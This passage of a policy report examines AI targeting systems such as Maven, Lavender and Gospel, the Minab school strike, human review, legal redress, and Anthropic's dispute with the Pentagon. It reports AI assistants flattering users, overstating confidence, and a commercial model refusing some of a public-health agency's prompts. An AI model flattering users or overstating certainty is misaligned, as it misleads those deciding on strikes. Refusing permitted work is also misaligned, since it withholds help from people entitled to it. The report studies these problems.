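### Why human review fails

A reviewer can reject a recommendation only if they have time to examine it, and AI can increase the number of recommendations much faster than an army can train reviewers. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war an AI system produced 100 in one day, half of which the military attacked. Journalists have linked these figures to the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to strike.

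Taken literally, this is an increase of about 700 times, but it compares a wartime day with peacetime years, and Kohavi had an interest in presenting the system as a success. The figures also do not include how many analysts checked the targets. Still, they make it hard to believe that each target got as much attention as before.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people instead of buildings, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. The report drew on interviews with six intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, called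 the system a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues believe that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a slower review would not have corrected it. But that doesn't justify the system's use. If the reported 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and somebody had to decide that this was acceptable.

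Staffing figures for Maven suggest how little time reviewers may have. Kahn and colleagues cite research on a US Army corps that used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had to review 1,000 targets in a day, they would have about 14 minutes of working time for each target, while a staff of 2,000 would have 24 hours. This is only an illustration, because US forces had prepared many of the Iranian targets long before and the number of reviewers is not public. It does suggest that Maven's smaller staff, one of its main attractions, may mean less human review.

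Adding a second reviewer, the usual remedy, works only if the second can catch errors that the first misses. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an AI system makes 20 wrong recommendations and each reviewer independently catches 80% of them. On average, one reviewer lets 4 errors through, and two let through fewer than 1. Now suppose that 10 of the 20 errors come from an out-of-date database that both reviewers consult, so neither can detect them. One reviewer then lets 12 errors through, and two let through about 10. In such a case, giving the first reviewer a recent photograph would be far more useful than hiring the second.

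Time pressure is worst when a system finds something in the middle of an operation. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that during the 2019 US raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The vehicle was carrying three men, whom the survivor described as farm workers on their way home. Two died and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to work out who was in it, and the detection created pressure to do so at once.

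### The Minab school strike

In one of the first explanations of the strike on the school in Minab, officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake. A week later, former officers and others familiar with the bombing campaign gave Semafor a fuller account. The compound was probably on a target list that analysts had built up over decades, and the analysts had missed visible changes to the site or failed to record the school. Human reviewers should have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. AI, which can compare satellite images and search business listings quickly, might have caught the mistake.

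Later reporting supports the claim that people made the original error, but it also describes several other errors. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground at the site for years. Some analysts noticed, but nobody updated the main targeting database, according to Bloomberg's September investigation, as summarised in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The databases also carried warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, according to sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

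Most of the specialists who might have slowed the process were gone. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike.

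Maven's part is harder to establish. It recommended the site, and it cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Its maker, Palantir, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The staff's expectation and Palantir's statement both come secondhand from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), in a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes well beyond the evidence. If both are accurate, some staff thought the software was checking the data, while Palantir thought that was the staff's job.

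Whether AI influenced the decision depends on what commanders would have done without Maven. They might well have struck the school anyway, since it had been on file as a military site for years. The evidence that Maven caused the error is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that the speed Maven made possible, together with too much trust in Maven, removed chances to catch the error. It is fair to say that "humans, not AI" got the facts wrong, but oversight should also address that speed and excessive trust.

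No official finding has settled the matter. An independent officer submitted a report to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had still not released the report's conclusions as of 26 November, O'Connor writes. By early July, the military had not ordered the last stage of its standard damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts review all the relevant imagery again, according to Cohen. One US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced that stage, but another source said the two could have run at the same time. US forces kept striking Iran in the meantime. The commentator Hudson points out that the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record, with long-term funding, in March, when the inquiry had barely begun.

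Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine made the decision. Without checks, an army cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so companies don't build them.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*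 reports that some targeting experts want to go further and have software check every target against services such as Google Maps.

An AI system that consistently checked targets against public maps could have stopped the Minab strike, because the maps had information that the military's database lacked. This is a serious argument for using more AI in review. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself, and officers who know that software has checked a target may look at it less carefully. Only a test with real staff would show whether the new checks reduce errors overall.

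Airports test baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage and recording how many the screeners catch. An army could do the same in exercises by adding to the recommended targets a school that still carries an outdated military label, then counting how often reviewers noticed. It could repeat the test at 10, 100 and 1,000 targets a day to find the pace at which review stops working. The results would give a commander a defensible limit on how many recommendations each reviewer should handle, which no current rule provides.

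### One testing body for both settings

Two government institutes already work on both AI's influence on people and national security. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, tests whether advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Its researchers also took part in the experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, works with defence and intelligence agencies on security testing. In 2025 it measured how easily attackers could hijack models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and how often those models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

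These institutes show that one staff can study persuasion and security together, but not that one body can oversee AI in both military and civilian settings. They work more like laboratories than regulators. Most of their security work concerns what criminals or foreign states might do with general-purpose models, and neither institute decides whether an army may use a targeting system.

A shared laboratory would make good use of scarce expertise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that militaries worldwide worry that they lack the AI expertise to keep their rules up to date. The United States is partly responsible for its own shortage, because Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink to 46 people in May 2025, about half its previous size. Few people know how to measure both a model's errors and its users' reactions to them, and government agencies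 already compete with AI companies to hire them.

The other argument for sharing is that military and civilian settings use the same models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Those results would be useful to an army that plans to let officers question a language model about its recommendations.

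The objections are stronger for complete systems than for the models inside them. A realistic test of Maven needs military imagery, much of it classified, and must simulate an enemy who hides. A Ukrainian source told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. A laboratory used to testing consumer products might not think to test for camouflage.

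The acceptable error rate differs too, and this changes how much testing a system needs. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. (If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*.) After 300 trials without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. That would be more than good enough for a chatbot that recommends novels, but a system that recommends 1,000 targets a day could get ten of them wrong. To lower that limit to one a day, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a serious error. An army might not manage that many in years of exercises, although a shopping company could collect 3,000 conversations in an afternoon.

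Human reviewers can catch some of the remaining errors, so armies rely on them heavily. But witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An army that cannot run enough trials therefore has more reason to measure how well its reviewers perform, rather than count their presence as a safeguard.

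Because models can be tested separately from complete systems, one body could test general-purpose models for both military and civilian use, covering persuasion, false claims and the reliability of stated confidence. It could also develop and publish testing methods, such as planting known errors. Military and civilian institutions would then each set their own limits and test the finished system with their own users. At Minab, by the accounts so far, the main failures were in a database, a staffing decision and an order to hurry, and laboratory tests of a model would not have revealed them. Central Command would have had to run the planted-school test itself, using its own records and working at the speed it planned to fight.

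## Secrecy, outside scrutiny and redress

Tests and human reviewers will miss some errors, so oversight also depends on what happens after a harmful decision. Outsiders can often examine an AI system that misleads consumers, regulators can fine the company, and users can sue. But when a military system contributes to a wrongful death, the armed forces usually investigate themselves in secret, and courts rarely hear the case.

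### Audits, researchers and fines

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess the risks of its recommender systems. If their opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow their recommendations or why it won't. It must also publish the audit report, but it can remove confidential information from the public version and send regulators the full one. The company chooses and pays its auditors, which gives them some reason to be lenient.

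Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to a platform's data. Regulators can also make the company explain how it designed and tested its algorithms. Researchers can apply through a national regulator for internal data if they study risks to society, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will make their results public free of charge. A platform can object that the data would reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, but it must then offer another way to meet the request. This access could help with research like the experiments on feeds and chatbots, where researchers had no access to the companies' systems and so had to rely on a browser extension or build their own chatbot.

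In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the European Commission issued the first fine under the DSA. It fined the social network X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, misleading users with its blue check marks, and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has since turned to addictive design, flagging TikTok's in February 2026 and Instagram's and Facebook's in April, according to the Centre for Future Generations. These rules do not apply to a chatbot in its own app unless the Commission designates it as a very large search engine.

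People can also sue. The DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's violations. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product, so people can claim if defective AI injures them, including psychologically. These rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and do not cover products that merely disappoint the buyer.

In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The suit put pressure on the companies, which agreed to settle in January 2026, but no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

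Lawsuits work best when the harm is large and its victims notice it. Most shoppers in the book experiment did not notice that a chatbot was steering them, and few people would sue over buying a novel. When harms are small and hidden, consumers depend on regulators and researchers who can inspect the system.

### Suing over a military decision

In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Relatives of the passengers killed sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. US law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over combat in wartime, and the court held that the same reasoning protected the contractors. The law also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. A family from Minab would therefore have to overcome at least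 two legal bars before a judge considered what Maven had recommended.

The airliner victims' families eventually received money after Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay them $61.8 million without admitting liability. This took eight years and required a government willing to pursue the claim. The US military can also make voluntary payments to injured civilians and bereaved families, and in 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them. But nobody has a right to a payment, and the military decides who qualifies.

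Contractors also have a defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. The maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that the maker knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives an AI supplier a reason to disclose its system's known failures to the army, but not to anyone else.

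Even when a case can proceed, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber had asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report contained military secrets, and the Court accepted that claim without reading the report. The report became public about half a century later. It described maintenance failures and revealed little or nothing about secret equipment. Many secrecy claims may be justified, but a court cannot identify the unjustified ones without examining the evidence.

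British law leaves slightly more room for lawsuits. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the families of British soldiers killed in Iraq argued that the ministry had failed to provide suitable equipment and training. The UK Supreme Court let their claims proceed, reasoning that the immunity for decisions in combat does not automatically cover earlier decisions about equipment and training. The ruling shows that judges can separate the purchase of a targeting system, where there is time for care, from an order to fire, though it does not give foreign victims of a strike an easy route to court.

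### Inquiries inside government

Without a court, the facts usually have to come from the military. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon's top general called it a "righteous strike". After journalists reconstructed the targeted driver's movements that day, the Pentagon admitted its mistake. The Air Force's inspector general then found several errors, including confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. He found no violation of law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The inquiry helped explain why the strike went wrong, but it might have uncovered much less if reporters had not challenged the first account.

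The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent than a unit's chain of command and reports to Congress as well as to the Defense Secretary. The secretary can stop an investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

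Facts about military AI sometimes become public by accident, such as through a lawsuit against a private company. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer submitted a sworn statement in a lawsuit against xAI, which makes Grok. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the officer disclosed that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in the Maven targeting system, and that this work helped deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

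### Why military AI may be "abnormal"

Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that military AI is an "abnormal" technology. Sullivan is responding to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. They expect it to spread gradually because organisations are cautious and changing how they work is expensive. They accept that the military may be an exception, and Sullivan gives reasons for thinking it is.

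Military rivalry creates pressure to adopt AI quickly. A hospital loses little by waiting a year for better evidence, but an army fears that its enemy will not wait. Sullivan's main evidence is the Pentagon's 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy, which describes AI adoption as a race in which "speed wins". It tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Exercises without meaningful use of AI face a review for "resourcing adjustment", so a cautious unit could lose money.

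Other people also bear most of the harm from the military's mistakes. A company with a bad hiring tool may lose customers or a lawsuit, but taxpayers pay for the army's failed software, and civilians may be hurt or killed when it hits the wrong target. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic for competing products. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the Pentagon can absorb losses no business would accept. He also points to a Ukrainian programme that lets foreign companies test weapons at the front. The head of the agency that runs it advertises that companies need not wait months for permits. Ukrainian soldiers and nearby civilians bear the risk, though Ukraine is fighting for survival and may reasonably think it worth taking.

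Military failures are also easier to hide than civilian ones. If a chatbot invents a legal precedent, a judge may notice, and if a hiring tool discriminates, applicants can sue. After an air strike, the military may not know who was in the building, and its staff have reasons to record the strike as a success. Sullivan cites military research that attributed about half of the civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Classification keeps outsiders from checking. The acceleration strategy has classified annexes, and it calls for a "wartime approach to blockers".

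Sullivan infers that civilian tools, such as transparency duties and risk management, may fail if governments simply copy them into the military. These tools were designed for organisations that adopt technology slowly, bear the consequences of their mistakes and face outside review.

The strategy is good evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders want, but it does not show how units behave, and it comes from one administration. The same department set up a large programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022, so it can choose caution. Sullivan also overstates the contrast with civilian life when it comes to AI influence. His civilian examples are failures that somebody notices, but covert steering succeeds by going unnoticed, and a company can profit from it. A platform that slightly shifts the opinions of millions of users may also harm people who never use it. These problems are reasons to doubt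 that civilian oversight reliably corrects itself, but they do not show that military oversight does.

### The case for an outside overseer

The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. If armies rarely face consequences for their mistakes and seldom hear about them from others, they need an outside overseer more than companies do. Markets and courts already correct some failures in consumer products, but an outside overseer may be the only one to correct failures in the military.

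This argument depends on how much the overseer can see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers, courts and the company itself catch 60% of a consumer system's serious failures, while an army catches only 10% of the serious failures in its own system. An overseer who finds half of the remaining failures would catch an additional 20% of the total in the consumer case and 45% in the military case. But if secrecy limits the military overseer to finding a fifth of the remaining failures, that 45% drops to 18%, slightly less than in the consumer case, even though the military system has more need for oversight.

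Sullivan would probably accept much of this. He asks for stronger reviews before deployment and for institutions that can hold armies to account while working under secrecy. His argument counts much more against tools that rely on outsiders noticing a failure, such as lawsuits and open research, than against tools that rely on compelled access, such as inspections and demands for records. The DSA has tools of both kinds, and its audit rules allow for a full report to the regulator and a shorter one for the public. An army could not publish as much as a platform does, but it could use that arrangement.

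### Oversight under secrecy

Armies keep different things secret for different reasons, and some of those reasons expire. The table gives one possible way to divide the information.

| Information | Reason for secrecy | Who could see it at once | When it could become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned targets | The enemy could move or defend them | Cleared reviewers | Usually after the attack |
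| Intelligence sources | Exposure could endanger people or end access | A few cleared reviewers | Perhaps never |
| A system's weaknesses | The enemy could exploit them | Cleared reviewers and a closed committee | After a fix |
| Total strikes and known civilian casualties | Limited after the operation | The legislature | Within months |

Cleared reviewers are people outside the chain of command who have permission to read classified files. Britain already uses them to oversee surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, senior judges must approve the most intrusive warrants, and their inspectors examine the agencies' records and help produce a public annual report. Reviewers could check an AI targeting system's past recommendations without delaying new ones. If 1% of recommendations contained a serious error, a random sample of 300 would very probably include at least one. The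 reviewers would need complete records and enough knowledge to recognise the error.

Reviewers with clearance to see secret material can still be dismissed. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could examine secret surveillance programmes, but the Trump administration dismissed members in January 2025 and left the board unable to function, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Members of a similar board for military AI would need fixed terms and protection from dismissal, and even these might not be enough.

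In a closed hearing, officials answer legislators or a judge in private. Unlike expert reviewers, legislators can change the law and cut funding, but they often lack technical staff, depend on the officials they question, and cannot tell voters what they learned. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) addresses what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

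Courts can use closed hearings too. Since 2013, British judges in civil cases have been able to consider secret evidence that the claimant cannot see. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the claimant's interests. This is unfair to claimants, who cannot answer evidence they do not know about, but it could still be better than the result in *Reynolds*, where nobody outside the government read the report. A British public inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by special forces in Afghanistan has also taken much of its evidence in private and published summaries. It began about a decade after most of the events.

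Delayed publication is more useful for the public record than for correcting errors, because a report that appears after two years could describe software that an army has replaced several times. The delay also needs a fixed end, or a ministry could extend it indefinitely. A reasonable combination would be to give cleared reviewers immediate access, set a deadline for publishing whatever no longer helps an enemy, and have an independent person decide on exceptions.

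Secrecy is therefore a good objection to giving every university access to Maven's data, the way Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to a platform's data, but a weak one to outside scrutiny in general. None of these arrangements would compensate victims. A government could pay injured civilians without requiring them to prove fault, which would avoid a dispute over secret evidence. Someone would still have to confirm that a strike caused the injury, and the cleared reviewers could do that.

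### What Congress has proposed

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Pentagon to report to Congress any waiver of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. This rule has a limited effect on decision-support software, because systems outside the directive need no waiver. The act also calls for a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the legal research institute LawAI.

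Senators proposed much more in May and June 2026. Just Security compares six bills.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Testing throughout a system's life; notice to Congress before some exemptions |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | An accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements; a store of incident records |
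| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Three prohibitions, including one on lethal force without human judgment |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Audit records for high-consequence uses; notice to Congress, with delay for security |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Retention of records on targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | A study of how AI affects personnel's skills |

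Slotkin's bill sets an unusually concrete test for waiving its ban on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The Defense Secretary could waive the ban only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. The bill doesn't define "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called a loophole. The arms control writer Michael Klare thought the exceptions were strict, but conceded that the Defense Department "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

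The Senate Armed Services Committee put several of these ideas into its version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. It approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Senator Kelly voted against the bill despite its AI provisions, citing its cost and the lack of transparency over the war with Iran.

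*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework based mainly on the Coons-Reed bill. Commanders would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. Those records would be valuable to any outside reviewer. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the administration had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

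The House version covered decision support more explicitly. It required the Pentagon to update its policy to include AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). This wording comes close to a legal definition of military AI influence and would clearly cover Maven. The House bill also required a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. But it left most of the details to the Pentagon, while the Senate committee wrote more of them into its text.

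Both versions had a gap in what they would record. The Senate's incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a targeting system correctly processes an outdated record and recommends a school as a target, officials could decide that the software had not failed. Just Security notes that few of the Senate bills specifically require reports on civilian harm, and that none systematically requires assessments of the harm AI might cause civilians. A repository that recorded each case of civilian harm and then traced any role software played would capture more of the cases that matter. It would also include many cases in which AI played no part, which would be useful for comparison.

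The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiators' compromise between the House bill and the committee's version. The compromise authorises about $1.14 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The negotiators could change or drop any of the AI provisions described above, so those provisions are best treated as proposals unless they appear in the final text.

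### The debate in Britain

British ministers can send forces into action without a vote in Parliament. The House of Commons usually debates major deployments first, under a convention that dates from the 2003 Iraq war, but the convention is not law and has exceptions for emergencies. It also doesn't cover the choice of software, so a government could buy a targeting system and use it for years without asking Parliament to approve the purchase or the use.

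In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the government to give Parliament enough time and information to scrutinise its policy. The committee accepted that some of the information would be sensitive, but said there were established ways to handle it and that secrecy should not be used to avoid accountability. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control as Britain speeds up its adoption of military AI.

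Ministers can reply that publishing a system's limits would help an enemy, and that Parliament already has a Defence Committee to question them. That committee works mostly in public and has no general right to see classified material. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material, takes evidence in private and publishes reports with sensitive passages removed. It oversees the intelligence agencies and some military intelligence work, but not military operations. Parliament could extend its remit to targeting software, or set up a similar committee for defence. This model's main weakness is that the prime minister can, after consulting the committee, remove passages from its reports on security grounds, so the government that used the software would make the final decision on what the public learned.

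## When the same model serves both customers

Armies and consumer companies mostly answer to different overseers, but they increasingly buy AI from the same few developers. A developer's choices can therefore affect a shopper and a targeting officer, and a rule that binds the developer might protect both. How well such a rule would work depends on which of a model's behaviours the developer sets and which its customers set later.

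### From one model to two products

A general-purpose model reaches its users in four stages. In training, the developer has the model learn from huge amounts of text and then adjusts its behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. The developer then writes a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Next, the developer or, often, another company integrates the model by connecting it to data and other software and giving it standing instructions. Finally, an organisation deploys the finished product to its staff or the public.

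A bookshop might connect a model to its catalogue, instruct it to promote sponsored titles and put it on a website. A military contractor might connect the same model to intelligence databases and maps, and an army might then give it to targeting staff.

The best public account of the military version comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov has different protections from the commercial version.

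| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic supplies dedicated models |
| Monitoring during use | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means |

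Once Anthropic has delivered the military model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. Any bad behavior that the model learns in training and the tests miss will therefore remain until the model is replaced.

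### Behaviours that reach both customers

One such habit is agreeing with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found that all of them tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Training was probably part of the cause, because raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it made the chatbot too flattering. If a military version kept this habit, it might identify a building as a command post more confidently when an officer asked "Is this the command post?" than when the officer asked "What is this building?"

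Training can also make a model overstate its confidence. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" compared the model's probabilities with its results on a multiple-choice exam. The probabilities matched its accuracy closely before the last stage of training and less closely afterwards. A company that integrates a model can partly correct this by checking the model's stated probabilities against outcomes. Armies will find that difficult for targeting, because they often do not learn the outcome.

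Refusals are the clearest case of a setting meant for the public affecting a government agency. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model to the agency's work. Developers can apparently adjust refusals for a particular customer, so refusals may be easier to set separately for each customer than a general tendency to agree or to sound certain.

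There is little evidence that these habits reach targeting officers. Neither the study of flattery nor the GPT-4 report tested a model inside military software, and no public test seems to show whether the habits persist after a model is trained for military use and integrated into military systems. A contractor could reduce them by having the model answer only narrow questions, or make them worse by instructing it to be decisive.

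Experiments on civilians also show how much depends on the later stages. Salvi and colleagues, and Velez and colleagues, turned ordinary chatbots into persuaders through instructions alone. A good result in a test of the model alone therefore does not show that the finished product is safe. A bad result is more useful because it gives testers in both settings a specific problem to look for.

### The EU's duties on models

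The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build with them. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

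The code names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort what people believe or do. The code addresses manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions. The second group could clearly include a military commander, even though the code comes from a civilian law. But the definition would not cover a model that accurately relays an outdated record to an officer who trusts it too much, which is closer to what reportedly happened at Minab.

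These duties probably still apply to a developer that also sells its model to an army. The Act's military exclusion refers to AI "systems", not models, and a model on general sale is not exclusively military anyway. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, for example, would not exempt it from assessing the Claude models it offers in Europe.

The protection for military uses is much weaker. The Act defines systemic risks by their effects on the EU, so a developer probably does not have to assess the danger to a family in Iran. A version made only for US security agencies may never enter the EU market. Contractors that adapt a model also usually escape these duties, because under the Commission's guidelines a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Armies therefore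 benefit mainly from problems the developer fixes before it makes a separate military version.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract in July 2025. Anthropic's terms let military customers use its models for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

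That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's AI portal for staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

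In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth said, the department would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, or might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

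Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls it unprecedented. Negotiations continued. On 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

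US forces were striking Iran by 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Defense One reported that they used Maven, which included Claude. The military was apparently using software in a war from a supplier it was about to label a security risk. The phase-out period allowed this. Claude's contribution to any particular strike is not publicly known.

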